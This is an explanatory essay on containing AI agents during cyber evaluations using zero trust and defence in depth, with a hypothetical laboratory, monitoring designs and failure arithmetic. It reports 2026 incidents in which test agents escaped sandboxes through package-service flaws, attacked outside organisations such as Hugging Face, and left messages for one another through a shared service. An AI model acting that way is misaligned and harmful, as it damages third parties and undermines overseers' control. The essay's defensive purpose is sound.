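# Zero Trust and Defence in Depth in the Containment of AI Systems

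## AI test environments and what containment means

In AI testing, containment means keeping a system's actions and their effects within the resources its operators meant it to have. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of a closed test environment and broke into production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI developer Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) soon reported that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations. OpenAI's technical report on the incident called for "multiple, overlapping, and independent" security controls. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) draws the same lesson under the name of defence in depth, which means arranging several different barriers so that no single failure defeats the protection.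 Security engineers often pair it with zero trust, an approach that grants no request access merely because it comes from inside the network. Both practices are older than AI agents, and how well they apply to agents depends on how laboratories test them and where an agent could find a way out.

### Agents and evaluations

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in many steps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model writes a request for an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model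 signals that the task is complete or when it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and a run is one attempt at one task. Cyber evaluations measure hacking skill, and many use capture-the-flag tasks, which human security specialists also train on. In its version, Anthropic gives the model a fictional scenario and tells it that some secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by whatever method it can find. ExploitGym, the evaluation that OpenAI was running in July, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Other tests take place on a cyber range, a simulated network built to resemble a real organisation's.

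Irregular, a company that builds cyber evaluations for AI developers, typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, usually within 48 to 72 hours, according to its paper *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A single simulation can go on for hundreds of turns. Nobody reads all of this as it happens, and attacks appear throughout because attacking is the task. Hostile-looking behaviour in a cyber evaluation is therefore not a sign that something has gone wrong unless the agent is attacking a machine it was not meant to attack.

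### Why developers reduce the safeguards

The protections around a publicly released model include classifiers, which are separate filters that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Developers often switch these off in cyber evaluations. If a filter stops an attempted attack, the score reflects the filter, and the developer learns little about what the model could do if the filter failed. OpenAI runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate a model's maximum capability, and uses the result to decide which safeguards the released model needs. AISI, which tests companies' models for the British government, also tests models without classifiers, with the developers' permission. AISI's *Incident Report* says the aim is to measure models under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, including open internet access.

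The term "reduced safeguards" covers several set-ups. Anthropic's models ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training; they were not the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. OpenAI's models lacked the cyber safeguards used in deployment, the system prompt (the standing instructions that a released model receives) and the automatic review of risky actions.

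These omissions can change a model's behaviour a great deal. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the system prompt and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product could cut the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. The test didn't measure how much hacking skill the same change would hide, so it doesn't establish that testers should keep the prompt and software in place. For now, developers accept the riskier configuration to get a reliable measurement, which makes safety depend mostly on the test environment. Anthropic says such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

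### What a sandbox restricts, and why it has openings

The two broad ways to limit the harm an agent can do are to supervise its actions and to restrict what it is able to do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses "containment" to mean the second. Training and instructions make a harmful act less likely, but a model cannot damage a system that its environment cannot reach, whatever it attempts. Containment aims to cap the damage that a failure could do, which engineers call its blast radius.

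The main instrument is the sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which the agent's code runs. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) point out in *AI Sandboxes* that in computer security the term means a way of restricting an untrusted program's permissions and access to resources, while AI researchers also apply it to simulators and supervised trials. Only the security sense concerns containment, since a cyber range can imitate a company network convincingly and still have a live connection to the internet.

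The model usually sits outside the sandbox. In Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, the controlling program also stays outside and sends commands into the sandbox at the model's request (AISI, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*). The sandbox therefore confines the code that the agent causes to run. AISI grades that confinement on three independent scales: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host machine, and what network access it allows.

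A sandbox with no connections would be easy to reason about but useless for many tasks. An agent doing programming work needs software packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public collections. It also needs a command line and somewhere to keep files, and it is hard to predict which other tools a long task will require. AISI built its own toolkit partly because existing sandboxes ran code safely but cut the agent off from the internet or from files.

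OpenAI's research environment gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, in combinations that varied with the task. Some workloads were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI ran a package service inside its own network so that sandboxes would not contact public package repositories, and it provided web content through a centrally controlled cache for tasks that required browsing.

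Full web access is harder to justify. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test, because real attackers use the internet and a simulation without it may understate the danger. AISI left access open so that agents could download the tools they needed, but has since decided that someone must actively justify each grant of internet access. Realism is a good reason to allow access to the particular resources a test needs, but it doesn't justify an open connection.

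### A small imaginary laboratory

An invented laboratory with five parts shows how these systems relate to each other. It is far simpler than a real one. When AISI released its *Engineering Playbook*, it noted that researchers also need computers to host the models and a way to manage and audit calls to outside model providers. The example also leaves out the program that relays the model's commands. In the table, "must reach" means that the part must be able to open a connection; replies return over the same connection.

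| Part | What it is for | What it must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Runs the agent's commands during one run | Package proxy, results store |
| Package proxy | Fetches software packages from the internet on behalf of sandboxes and keeps copies | Internet gateway |
| Results store | Holds task files, logs and the agent's answers | Nothing |
| Cluster manager | Starts and stops the machines that the sandbox, proxy and store run on | Sandbox, package proxy, results store |
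| Internet gateway | Passes or blocks traffic between the laboratory and the internet | The public internet |

In an ordinary run, the cluster manager starts a machine with a fresh sandbox. The agent's code collects the task files from the results store and requests software from the package proxy. If the proxy has no copy, it fetches one through the gateway. The agent does its work, its answer goes into the results store, and the cluster manager shuts the sandbox down. The sandbox never needs to contact the gateway or the cluster manager directly. A run that requires web browsing would add one connection, from the sandbox to the gateway.

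The gateway is meant to control egress, which is network traffic leaving an environment. But the package proxy has its own egress, and every sandbox is allowed to connect to the proxy, so each sandbox has a transitive path to the internet, an indirect route through a system that can reach it. The path is harmless as long as the proxy only fetches packages. The proxy is also a shared service. The laboratory runs dozens of sandboxes at once, and a fault in the proxy, or a file left on it, can affect all of them.

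A sandbox needs a credential to write to the results store. A credential is a password, key or token that proves an identity to a system, and the actions the system permits that identity to take are its privileges. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *least privilege* as restricting users, and programs acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. In the laboratory, a sandbox's credential should let it read its own task and add its own answer, but not open the answers from other runs. The cluster manager needs much greater privileges because it can create and destroy machines, so its credentials should never be anywhere the agent's code can read.

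Without these limits, an intruder who has taken over one system can use it to get into others on the same network, often with credentials found along the way. This is called lateral movement. An intruder who went from the sandbox to the proxy, and from there to the cluster manager, would have moved laterally twice.

### Escapes and open paths

Suppose the laboratory's gateway refuses all traffic from sandboxes, but an agent finds a flaw in the package proxy and uses it to send other traffic through the proxy. This is an escape, because the agent got past a working barrier. If the gateway was already open to sandboxes, an agent that reached the internet through it would only have used an open path. An engineer might have opened the gateway for an afternoon's repairs and forgotten to close it, or the laboratory might have opened it on purpose for a browsing task.

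The public cases of 2026 include both escapes and cases in which the models had been given internet access. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the internal package service. Anthropic's models, in environments run by Irregular, had internet access because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed, although the prompt told the models that they had none. AISI had deliberately enabled access, and stated that its case did not involve a model escaping its sandbox. News coverage has tended not to distinguish between the two kinds of case. CyberScoop called the Irregular incidents escapes in its headline, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, although the article reports that Irregular had "unintentionally" provided the access.

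Escapes and open paths need different repairs. After an escape, a laboratory has to fix the broken barrier and ask why there was no other barrier behind it. If a path was left open, a stronger sandbox wall would not have helped. Checking every route before the run begins and deciding more firmly who gets access at all would be more useful. The two kinds of incident also provide different evidence about the model. An escape is evidence that the model could defeat a particular barrier in that setting. A model that used an open path may have done serious harm outside the sandbox, as some of these did, but the incident doesn't show whether a closed gateway would have stopped it.

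Some cases mix the two. OpenAI's package service had internet access by design, for downloading packages, so part of the route out already existed, but the agents still had to defeat the limits on its use. Weeks before the July break-in, agents had also used the service to leave messages for one another, and OpenAI found that they needed only the credentials it had given them to do so. Containment can also hold in one direction and be absent in another. AISI found no attempt by its agents to break into the institute's own systems, even while some were targeting strangers on the internet.

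### One strong outer wall

The older way to protect a network is the perimeter model, in which an organisation puts a strong barrier between itself and the outside world and trusts whatever is inside. In the imaginary laboratory the barrier is the gateway, which the staff configure carefully and keep up to date. Behind it, any part of the network can connect to any other, and each accepts requests from the rest because they come from a laboratory address. The area behind the gateway is an implicit trust zone, where whatever gets in faces no further checks.

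This design is attractive because there is one place to inspect and one set of rules to maintain, and researchers can add a new service without asking anyone to open a route to it. But Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication, observe that once attackers get through the perimeter, "further lateral movement is unhindered". They add that many organisations no longer have a single perimeter to defend because they have remote staff and use cloud services.

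The model allows more access than the laboratory needs. Five parts that may all contact one another have 5 × 4 = 20 possible connections, counting each direction separately. By the table, an ordinary run needs six of them: two from the sandbox, one from the proxy and three from the cluster manager. The fourteen unneeded connections include one from the sandbox to the cluster manager and one from the package proxy to the cluster manager. Even if the gateway had no flaws, an agent that gained control of the proxy could therefore send commands to the cluster manager, which creates machines and would carry out the commands because they came from inside.

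Testing AI agents also challenges the perimeter model's assumption that threats start outside and have to get in, because a cyber evaluation begins by placing untrusted code inside the perimeter and instructing it to attack something. Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the language model in an agent as operating systems treat a user, as an untrusted actor whose every action needs mediation. Rose and colleagues start from a corresponding premise for networks, that an attacker is already present and the organisation's own environment is no more trustworthy than anyone else's.

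## How zero trust works

If an attacker may already be inside the network, an internal address is no evidence that a request is safe. Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the organisation regards as compromised. Each decision involves authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request, and authorisation, which determines whether that requester may do this particular thing. Neither is ever certain, since someone may have stolen a password or taken over a laptop, so the aim is to reduce the uncertainty as far as is practical. A zero trust architecture is an organisation's plan for applying these ideas to its own machines, services and rules.

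Zero trust involves less suspicion than its name suggests. A zero trust network routinely grants access, but passing one check does not authorise everything the requester does afterwards.

### Where the idea came from

In the early 2000s, companies protected their networks mainly with firewalls, devices that filter traffic at the boundary. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) describes how growing traffic made firewalls hard to maintain, while new ways of working and doing business needed connections across the boundary. A group of security chiefs at large corporations began to campaign against relying on the boundary for protection. They had discussed the problem informally since the summer of 2003 and officially founded the Jericho Forum in January 2004, according to iTnews' *World without frontiers*. The name refers to the biblical city whose walls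 fell.

The Jericho Forum argued in its 2007 "commandments" that an asset is generally easier to protect the closer the protection is to it, and that every device should be able to follow its security rules on an untrusted network. It still gave boundary firewalls a role in basic protection. Spencer and Pizio add that the perimeter's advocates were less naive than later accounts suggest, and that the US military was pursuing similar ideas in a project called Black Core.

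John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research company Forrester, gave the approach its present name. Forrester's *A Look Back At Zero Trust* dates his concept to 2009. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) compares the usual corporate network to a sweet with a hard shell and a soft centre, but its main example is a theft involving someone whose job had given him access to passwords. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, and he could see clients' passwords. He helped criminals download credit reports, and the scheme went on until 2002, two years after he had left the company. The thieves obtained about 30,000 identities. Kindervag's remedy was to secure access to every resource regardless of location, keep privileges to a minimum, and inspect and log all traffic inside the network as well as at its edge. He included inspection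 because people with legitimate access may misuse it.

Google began BeyondCorp, its own version of zero trust, after a 2009 attack known as Operation Aurora, according to the project website *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) recommend assuming that an internal network is as dangerous as the public internet. Google put office computers on a network with no special privileges and moved its internal applications behind a proxy that anyone on the internet could reach but that let only approved users through. An engineer who wanted to review code had to use a company laptop with its own certificate, sign in, and obtain a short-lived token. On every request, the system checked that the engineer belonged to the engineering group, that the laptop was in good standing, and that both had a high enough trust level. The procedure was the same inside and outside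 Google's offices.

### The seven tenets

Rose and colleagues turn the idea into seven tenets, which they describe as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. In plain words:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection.
2. All communication must be secure wherever it comes from. A request from inside the network has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
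3. Access lasts for one session and covers only what the task needs. Permission to use one resource doesn't carry over to another.
4. The rules take account of current conditions, such as the requester's identity, the state of its machine, its past behaviour and the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the condition of all its machines and software, and may refuse connections from a machine with a known weakness.
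6. Checks come before access, and the system can repeat them during a session if something changes.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its machines, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve the rules.

Only one tenet of zero trust concerns network location, though most short descriptions focus on it. Much of the rest is the administrative work of finding out what the organisation owns, what each task requires and which connections people actually use. Google first ran its new rules in a logging mode, which recorded traffic that broke the rules but let it pass. According to Ward and Beyer, it began blocking such traffic only for users and devices with more than 99.99% of their traffic within the rules over 30 days. An AI laboratory has an extra reason to be this careful. If the access rules wrongly block a software package, an agent may fail a task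 it could have done, and the evaluation will understate its ability.

### Decision points, enforcement points and the space behind them

In a zero trust system, the person, program or machine that requests access to a resource is called the subject. A policy enforcement point sits between the subject and the resource, where it opens, monitors and closes connections. It forwards each request to a policy decision point, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine applies the rules and logs its decision. The policy administrator carries out the decision by instructing the enforcement point, and issues any temporary credential the session requires. These components communicate over a control plane, a channel that ordinary machines cannot reach directly. Traffic between the subject and the resource travels over a separate data plane.

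Rose and colleagues compare the implicit trust zone to an airport boarding area. Passengers go through security once, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. The checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it. Enforcement points on a network have the same limitation, so zero trust places them as close to the resources as possible to shrink the zone behind each one. The zone never disappears entirely, because the resource itself is still inside it. Even with a checkpoint directly in front of the imaginary laboratory's package proxy, a request that passes every check might still trigger a flaw in the proxy.

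A policy engine may require the subject to meet every condition on a list, or it may add up weighted evidence and compare the score with a threshold. It may also evaluate each request alone or consider the subject's recent history. Rose and colleagues recommend using the history where the infrastructure allows it, and give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the officer requests a hundred in one day, an engine that evaluates each request alone will approve them all, because the officer is allowed to open records, while an engine that tracks the history can raise an alert.

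### Three ways to build it

Rose and colleagues describe three approaches and expect a full solution to include elements of all of them. In enhanced identity governance, the rules depend mainly on who the subject is. The network may let everyone connect, but each resource accepts only identities with the right privileges. However, anyone with a basic connection can still explore the network or flood a service with traffic.

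Micro-segmentation places each resource, or a small group of related ones, on its own section of the network behind a gateway that acts as the enforcement point. Administrators must manage all these gateways and be able to change them quickly when threats or workflows change.

A software-defined perimeter uses a controller to create network paths on demand. The policy administrator sets up a path to a resource only after approving the subject. Until then, the subject may not be able to discover that the resource exists.

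A laboratory that tests an AI agent's hacking ability would be unwise to rely on identity governance alone, because the agent could spend its run looking for weak services. Dividing the network into segments, or opening connections only on demand, puts most of those services out of reach. Engineers can start from the example systems in NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, which come from a project with 24 collaborators and are voluntary to adopt.

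### One request for a software package

Suppose the imaginary laboratory puts enforcement points in front of its package proxy, results store, cluster manager and internet gateway, and runs a decision point on a separate control plane. An agent in run 412 needs a charting library to finish its task.

The subject is run 412, the code working on one task in one sandbox. When the cluster manager started the sandbox, it issued a digital certificate, valid only for this run, that the sandbox can use to prove its identity. The request for the library goes to the enforcement point in front of the package proxy, and the enforcement point forwards the details to the decision point.

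The policy engine checks that the certificate is genuine and current, that run 412 is still in progress, and that the sandbox is running an approved version of its software. It then looks up whether this task may use the library. It also compares the request with the run's history, because a thousandth package would be a reason to stop and call an engineer, even though a tenth might be unremarkable.

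If the request passes, the policy administrator opens a session in which the run may download that library and do nothing else. The run cannot upload a file to the proxy or change the proxy's settings. The session closes when the download finishes, or after five minutes if the download stalls. The log records the run, the library and its version, the time, the amount of data transferred, the decision and the rule that allowed the request. It also records refusals.

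If the proxy does not have a copy of the library, it becomes the subject of a new request at the internet gateway. It has its own certificate and may contact only the package collections that the laboratory has approved. Run 412's permission to use the proxy does not extend to the gateway.

Now the agent tries to open the answers from run 411. Its certificate worked a minute ago at the proxy, but the enforcement point at the results store sends the request to the policy engine for a new decision. The policy engine finds no rule that allows the request and denies it. A request to the cluster manager fails before any policy check, because the sandbox has no path to it.

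If the laboratory had relied only on perimeter security, the proxy, the results store and the cluster manager would all have accepted the agent's requests because they came from a laboratory address, and there would have been no session to expire. A log might have shown which machine had connected, but probably not which run or task was responsible. Both designs give the agent the library it needs, but they differ in how much else an agent can reach if it misbehaves and how easily staff can reconstruct what it did.

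### When the subject is an AI agent

Google's security engineers no longer consider BeyondCorp sufficient for agents. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) explains that BeyondCorp assumed that users were human and acted at human speed, and that access should be granted per application. Google now has to authorise tens of millions of machine-driven actions at once, far more than people could review. The paper also warns about "ambient authority", where an agent receives all the permissions of the person it works for, often including some that the person never needed.

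In a test laboratory, zero trust starts with a separate identity for each run. If forty sandboxes share a certificate, the decision point cannot identify which one made a request or give one task narrower permissions than another, and cancelling the certificate cuts off all forty. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that gives every agent its own certificate at the start. Each service along the chain can identify which agent made the request, and the agent can reach only the services that its rules permit. The platform also keeps passwords and keys out of the agent's compartment and supplies them only to the separate tool compartments that need them.

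Even a perfect identity check reveals less about an agent than about a conventional program. A program executes the code its developers wrote, so its identity is a fair guide to what it will do next, but an agent chooses its actions as it goes along. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that today's mechanisms authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but not the model, its instructions or the purpose of its next action. An agent can therefore pass the check and then depart from its assigned task. The cause might be prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, or a change in behaviour between versions of the model. Agents in a cyber evaluation may depart from their task without an outside attacker, since their task already involves breaking into something.

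### Nadella's comparison with insiders

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), an essay published in October, that companies should treat AI models as insider risks and manage them with the methods they use for powerful employees. Even without malice, any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. Companies have long managed this risk in people by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, reports that Nadella repeated the argument in Sydney in November, saying that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail.

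The central technical demand in Nadella's essay is that the controls sit outside the model. He traces this to an idea from 1970s computer security, that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. He also wants companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, and to ensure that an authorised person can pause it or shut it down mid-task. Zero trust partly meets this last requirement, because the policy administrator can end a session at any time. But the agent's code keeps running in the sandbox after the connection closes, so the laboratory must also be able to stop the machine.

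The comparison is useful because it lets a company choose its controls before anyone has established whether a model is trustworthy. But employers rely on references and the fear of dismissal or prosecution (Cummings received a 14-year sentence) as well as on technical controls. References and fear of punishment don't clearly carry over to a model, so a company has to rely more on the technical controls. Nadella offers design principles rather than test results, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells both AI services and security software.

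### An authorised agent with a bad plan

The main objection to using zero trust for containment is that it checks who is asking, while the danger may lie in what an authorised agent intends to do. Patel raised this objection in *Zero Trust Has a Blind Spot*, soon after the July break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that zero trust relies on the unstated assumption that a workload (a running program) will execute the code it was given. An agent instead interprets a goal, so it can pass every check while doing something nobody asked for.

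Patel is a founder of Nirmata, which sells software for enforcing rules on agents. The July break-in is an imperfect example of his point, because the agents acted outside their authorisation. By his own account, the sandbox limited egress to a single package proxy, and the agents defeated that limit. The messages that OpenAI's agents had earlier left for one another in the package service are a better example, because the agents needed only the credentials OpenAI had given them. An identity check would have approved the agents' requests. Permission to download but not to write, like that of run 412, would probably have prevented the messages.

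The objection is right about authentication. Rose and colleagues concede that an insider with valid credentials may still be able to use whatever the account can use. The defender has more options with authorisation, which determines what the account can use.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with a bad plan, even if nobody ever detects the plan. Run 412 could waste its packages or submit a false answer, but it couldn't read run 411's results. Narrow permissions are harder to set up than they sound, because someone has to know beforehand what the task requires. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual alternative on shared scientific computers, where an agent inherits its user's access. If the user works on three projects, the agent can open the data of all three.

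*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes finer limits. It ties credentials to a single task and moves the enforcement point to the tool call, when an agent asks to perform an action. The system allows the action, denies it or sends it for review, and logs the decision. In an evaluation with thousands of runs, people could review only a small share of the actions, so the rules would have to reserve review for unusual and serious requests.

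**Short-lived access.** Cummings's scheme continued for two years after he left, whereas run 412's certificate expires when the run ends. Expiry makes a forgotten or stolen credential much less useful later, but it does little to restrain the agent during the run, when the agent can carry out many actions in a few minutes. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), which covers chains of agents that delegate work to one another, notes that a valid credential further down the chain may no longer be safe to use after a security incident further up. The laboratory therefore needs a way to cancel credentials before they expire.

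**Checks on behaviour.** Li and colleagues built AEGIS to deal with the "hijacked authorized agent", an agent with valid credentials that an attacker has turned to another purpose. AEGIS gives each agent a profile of permitted behaviour based on its task. The profile covers which files the agent may open, which addresses it may contact, how much data it may send, which tools it may use, how long it may run and how it may interact with other agents. Software on each machine observes the requests that the agent's programs make to the operating system, and a central verifier compares them with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job down, withdraw access to files, suspend the job, or end it and cancel its credentials.

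The verifier also checks for patterns that appear only across several agents' records. If one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon after, the system raises an alert. A check like this might have drawn attention to the messages in OpenAI's package service.

In tests, AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers implemented, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate work they tried. The profiles alone had a 75% detection rate. Adding a list of known attack patterns raised it to 100%, but Li and colleagues observe that attackers can disguise their actions to evade such lists. The results support watching behaviour, but they don't show how well AEGIS would detect an unfamiliar attack. Even detection within a second can come too late to prevent a first harmful action.

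Behaviour is harder to judge in a cyber evaluation than in scientific work, because attacks are a normal part of the evaluation. A rule against "suspicious" commands would fire constantly. Rules that flag any connection to an address outside the cyber range are more promising, since the task only involves attacking machines inside it.

Some designers want the system to judge an agent's purpose as well. Valente and Zalewski illustrate this with SalesGenie, an invented agent that has permission to read sales reports but tries to open a sensitive strategy document. BeyondCorp allows the request because the agent and the person using it both have valid identities and machines. The newer design also takes into account that this person handles only certain regional accounts and that the document is used for company-wide financial reporting. It combines fixed rules with an AI system that assesses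 the context and can allow the action, refuse it or require further proof.

Nadella accepts that models can usefully test one another, but warns that relying on that second part may leave a company with one opaque model watching another, which he calls "nested black boxes". Valente and Zalewski's design partly addresses this concern, because its fixed rules set a minimum that applies whatever the AI system concludes. That minimum is the most important part for containment, because a laboratory can test whether a fixed rule blocks a connection but has no comparably reliable way to establish what an agent intends.

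### Attacks on the checks themselves

Zero trust creates new targets for attackers. The first threat Rose and colleagues list is subversion of the decision process. An administrator with access to the rules might change them without approval or make a mistake, and an attacker who took over the policy administrator could open connections that the rules forbid. They recommend monitoring these components and logging every configuration change for audit. In the imaginary laboratory, the cluster manager needs the same care because it issues the runs' certificates, and an agent that controlled it could create a new identity with any permissions.

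Stolen credentials remain a threat under zero trust. Attackers who cannot exploit a network location have more reason to target accounts, particularly those with access to something valuable. Zero trust limits an attacker to what the stolen account can reach, and a policy engine that considers past behaviour may detect a change in how the account is used. Stored traffic logs and access rules need some of the strictest protection, because an attacker could use them to learn how the network is laid out and which accounts have the most useful privileges.

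Other threats on the list concern availability and visibility. If the decision point or an enforcement point goes down, legitimate work stops, including evaluations. Encryption can also hide the contents of traffic from the organisation's monitors. Staff can still see where and when traffic is sent, but if an agent sent forbidden material to a permitted address, the address would not reveal it.

Rose and colleagues also discuss software agents that help administer the security system, and say it is unresolved how these agents should prove their identity. An agent may need only a simple key where a human administrator would need a second form of proof, and an attacker might trick the agent into granting access. A laboratory that let an AI agent manage the rules for its test sandboxes would face this problem. One wrong decision by the agent could open several enforcement points at once, so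 the laboratory would also need barriers that don't depend on the decision point.

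## How defence in depth works

Defence in depth assumes that any barrier, including a zero trust decision point, will sometimes fail. Of the several definitions in NIST's glossary entry *defense-in-depth*, the most useful for containment comes from a standard for industrial control systems. It requires "heterogeneous" technologies, rather than copies of the same barrier, so that one catches the attacks another misses.

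### From trenches to computer networks

The French and German armies of the First World War built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points, so that an enemy who overran the front line would still not break through. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the idea into nuclear safety in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. During the Second World War, the people responsible for the first plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, feared an explosive release of radiation, so they set up "lines of defense" that included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup power and cooling. The backup shutdown system had its own backup, a "last ditch" device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators' lives. The phrase "defense in depth" seems to have come into use at Hanford in 1958. It became established after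 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, used it in a 1965 letter to Congress about civilian reactors.

People have not always used or defined the term consistently since then (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, 2016). The practice has a clearer purpose, which is to compensate for imperfect knowledge (Drouin, *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, 2016). Engineers plan for every accident they can conceive of, but one they did not foresee may happen, or one they expected may take an unexpected form.

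Teitler (2016), in *DeMISTIfying Infosec*, credits the US National Security Agency (NSA) with first applying the military strategy to network security. The NSA's *Defense in Depth*, which dates from 2000 or later, argues that even the best security products have weaknesses, so an adversary will eventually find a usable one. Each barrier should therefore present "unique obstacles" and detect attacks as well as resist them. The NSA wrote on its website that the aim is for an adversary who breaks through one barrier to promptly meet another, and then another, until the attack ends.

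Some of the ideas behind defence in depth are older than the term. By the mid-1970s, computer scientists were recommending that important access require two separately held keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust could defeat the protection. They also advised designers to minimise mechanisms shared by all users, advice that applies to services like the imaginary laboratory's package proxy.

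### Preventing, detecting and limiting damage

Nuclear engineers give priority to prevention. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, so later measures are less effective and less predictable. The report arranges the protections in five levels, each taking effect if the one before it fails. The agency's 2024 guide, *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants*, still uses five levels. The right-hand column of the table gives rough counterparts for an AI laboratory.

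| Level | At a nuclear plant | In the imaginary laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation through cautious design and good construction | Give each sandbox only the connections its task needs |
| 2 | Detect failures and bring abnormal operation under control | Raise an alert and pause the run if a sandbox tries to contact the cluster manager |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Cut off all egress automatically on evidence of an escape |
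| 4 | Control severe conditions and stop them getting worse | Cancel credentials and shut down every affected machine |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a release outside the plant | Warn affected organisations and help them recover |

Level 1 is prevention, level 2 is mostly detection, and the rest limit damage. Unlike the other levels, detection protects nothing unless a person or an automatic system acts on it in time. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* makes this point about nuclear sites. Fences and alarms delay or detect an intruder, so they need a response to be of any use, even though they look like separate layers. In a laboratory, an alert that an engineer reads on Monday will not stop an agent that got out on Saturday, although it may help end the damage sooner.

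Studies of severe reactor accidents found that operators usually have substantial time between the first event and the point at which they can no longer save the core. A laboratory shouldn't count on the same margin, because an agent may need only minutes to go from one barrier to the next. The early responses therefore probably have to be automatic.

Another IAEA rule, which applies directly to AI containment, is that having several protections does not justify carrying on when one of them is missing. If the monitoring system is down, the laboratory should hold back new runs even though the sandbox and gateway are working. Staff will be strongly tempted to go ahead when they have two or three days to finish testing before a model's release.

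### The arithmetic of three barriers

The value of several barriers depends heavily on whether they fail together. The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real laboratory. Suppose that an agent has to pass three barriers to do harm outside, that each barrier fails in 1 run in 100, and that the failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one barrier makes the failure of another no more likely. All three then fail in the same run with probability

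0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or 1 run in a million. If *p* is the chance of a breach in one run, the chance of at least one breach in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 100,000 runs this comes to about 10%. (A laboratory that ran 5,000 simulations before each release would reach that total after 20 releases.) With a single barrier, the same laboratory could expect about 1,000 breaches.

If a shared flaw also opens all three barriers in 1 run in 10,000, the laboratory can expect ten breaches over the 100,000 runs, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000. The shared flaw occurs a hundred times less often than any one barrier fails, but it causes a hundred times as many breaches as the independent failures do. A fourth barrier wouldn't help if the same flaw opened it too.

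Security specialists have often doubted that probability applies to deliberate attacks, since attackers choose what they do. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender still doesn't know when the next successful attack will come or which flaws it will use. Any claim that a system is "sufficiently secure" relies on a judgement about those uncertainties, and stating it as a probability lets other people question it. The method is used here to compare designs, so the difference between two results matters more than the exact figures. Littlewood and Strigini don't expect it to yield precise forecasts.

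### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers call the second case a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several barriers at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the explanation into a root cause and a coupling factor. A faulty software update might be the root cause, and the coupling factor would be that all three barriers install it. Coupling factors include shared design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and physical location. An organisation can address the root cause by testing updates better, which makes faulty ones rarer, or the coupling factor by using different software on each barrier, so that one update doesn't reach them all.

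The most widely used way to put a number on the problem is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

The factor β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. In the worked example, each barrier fails in 1 run in 100 and the shared flaw causes a failure in 1 run in 10,000, so β is 1%.

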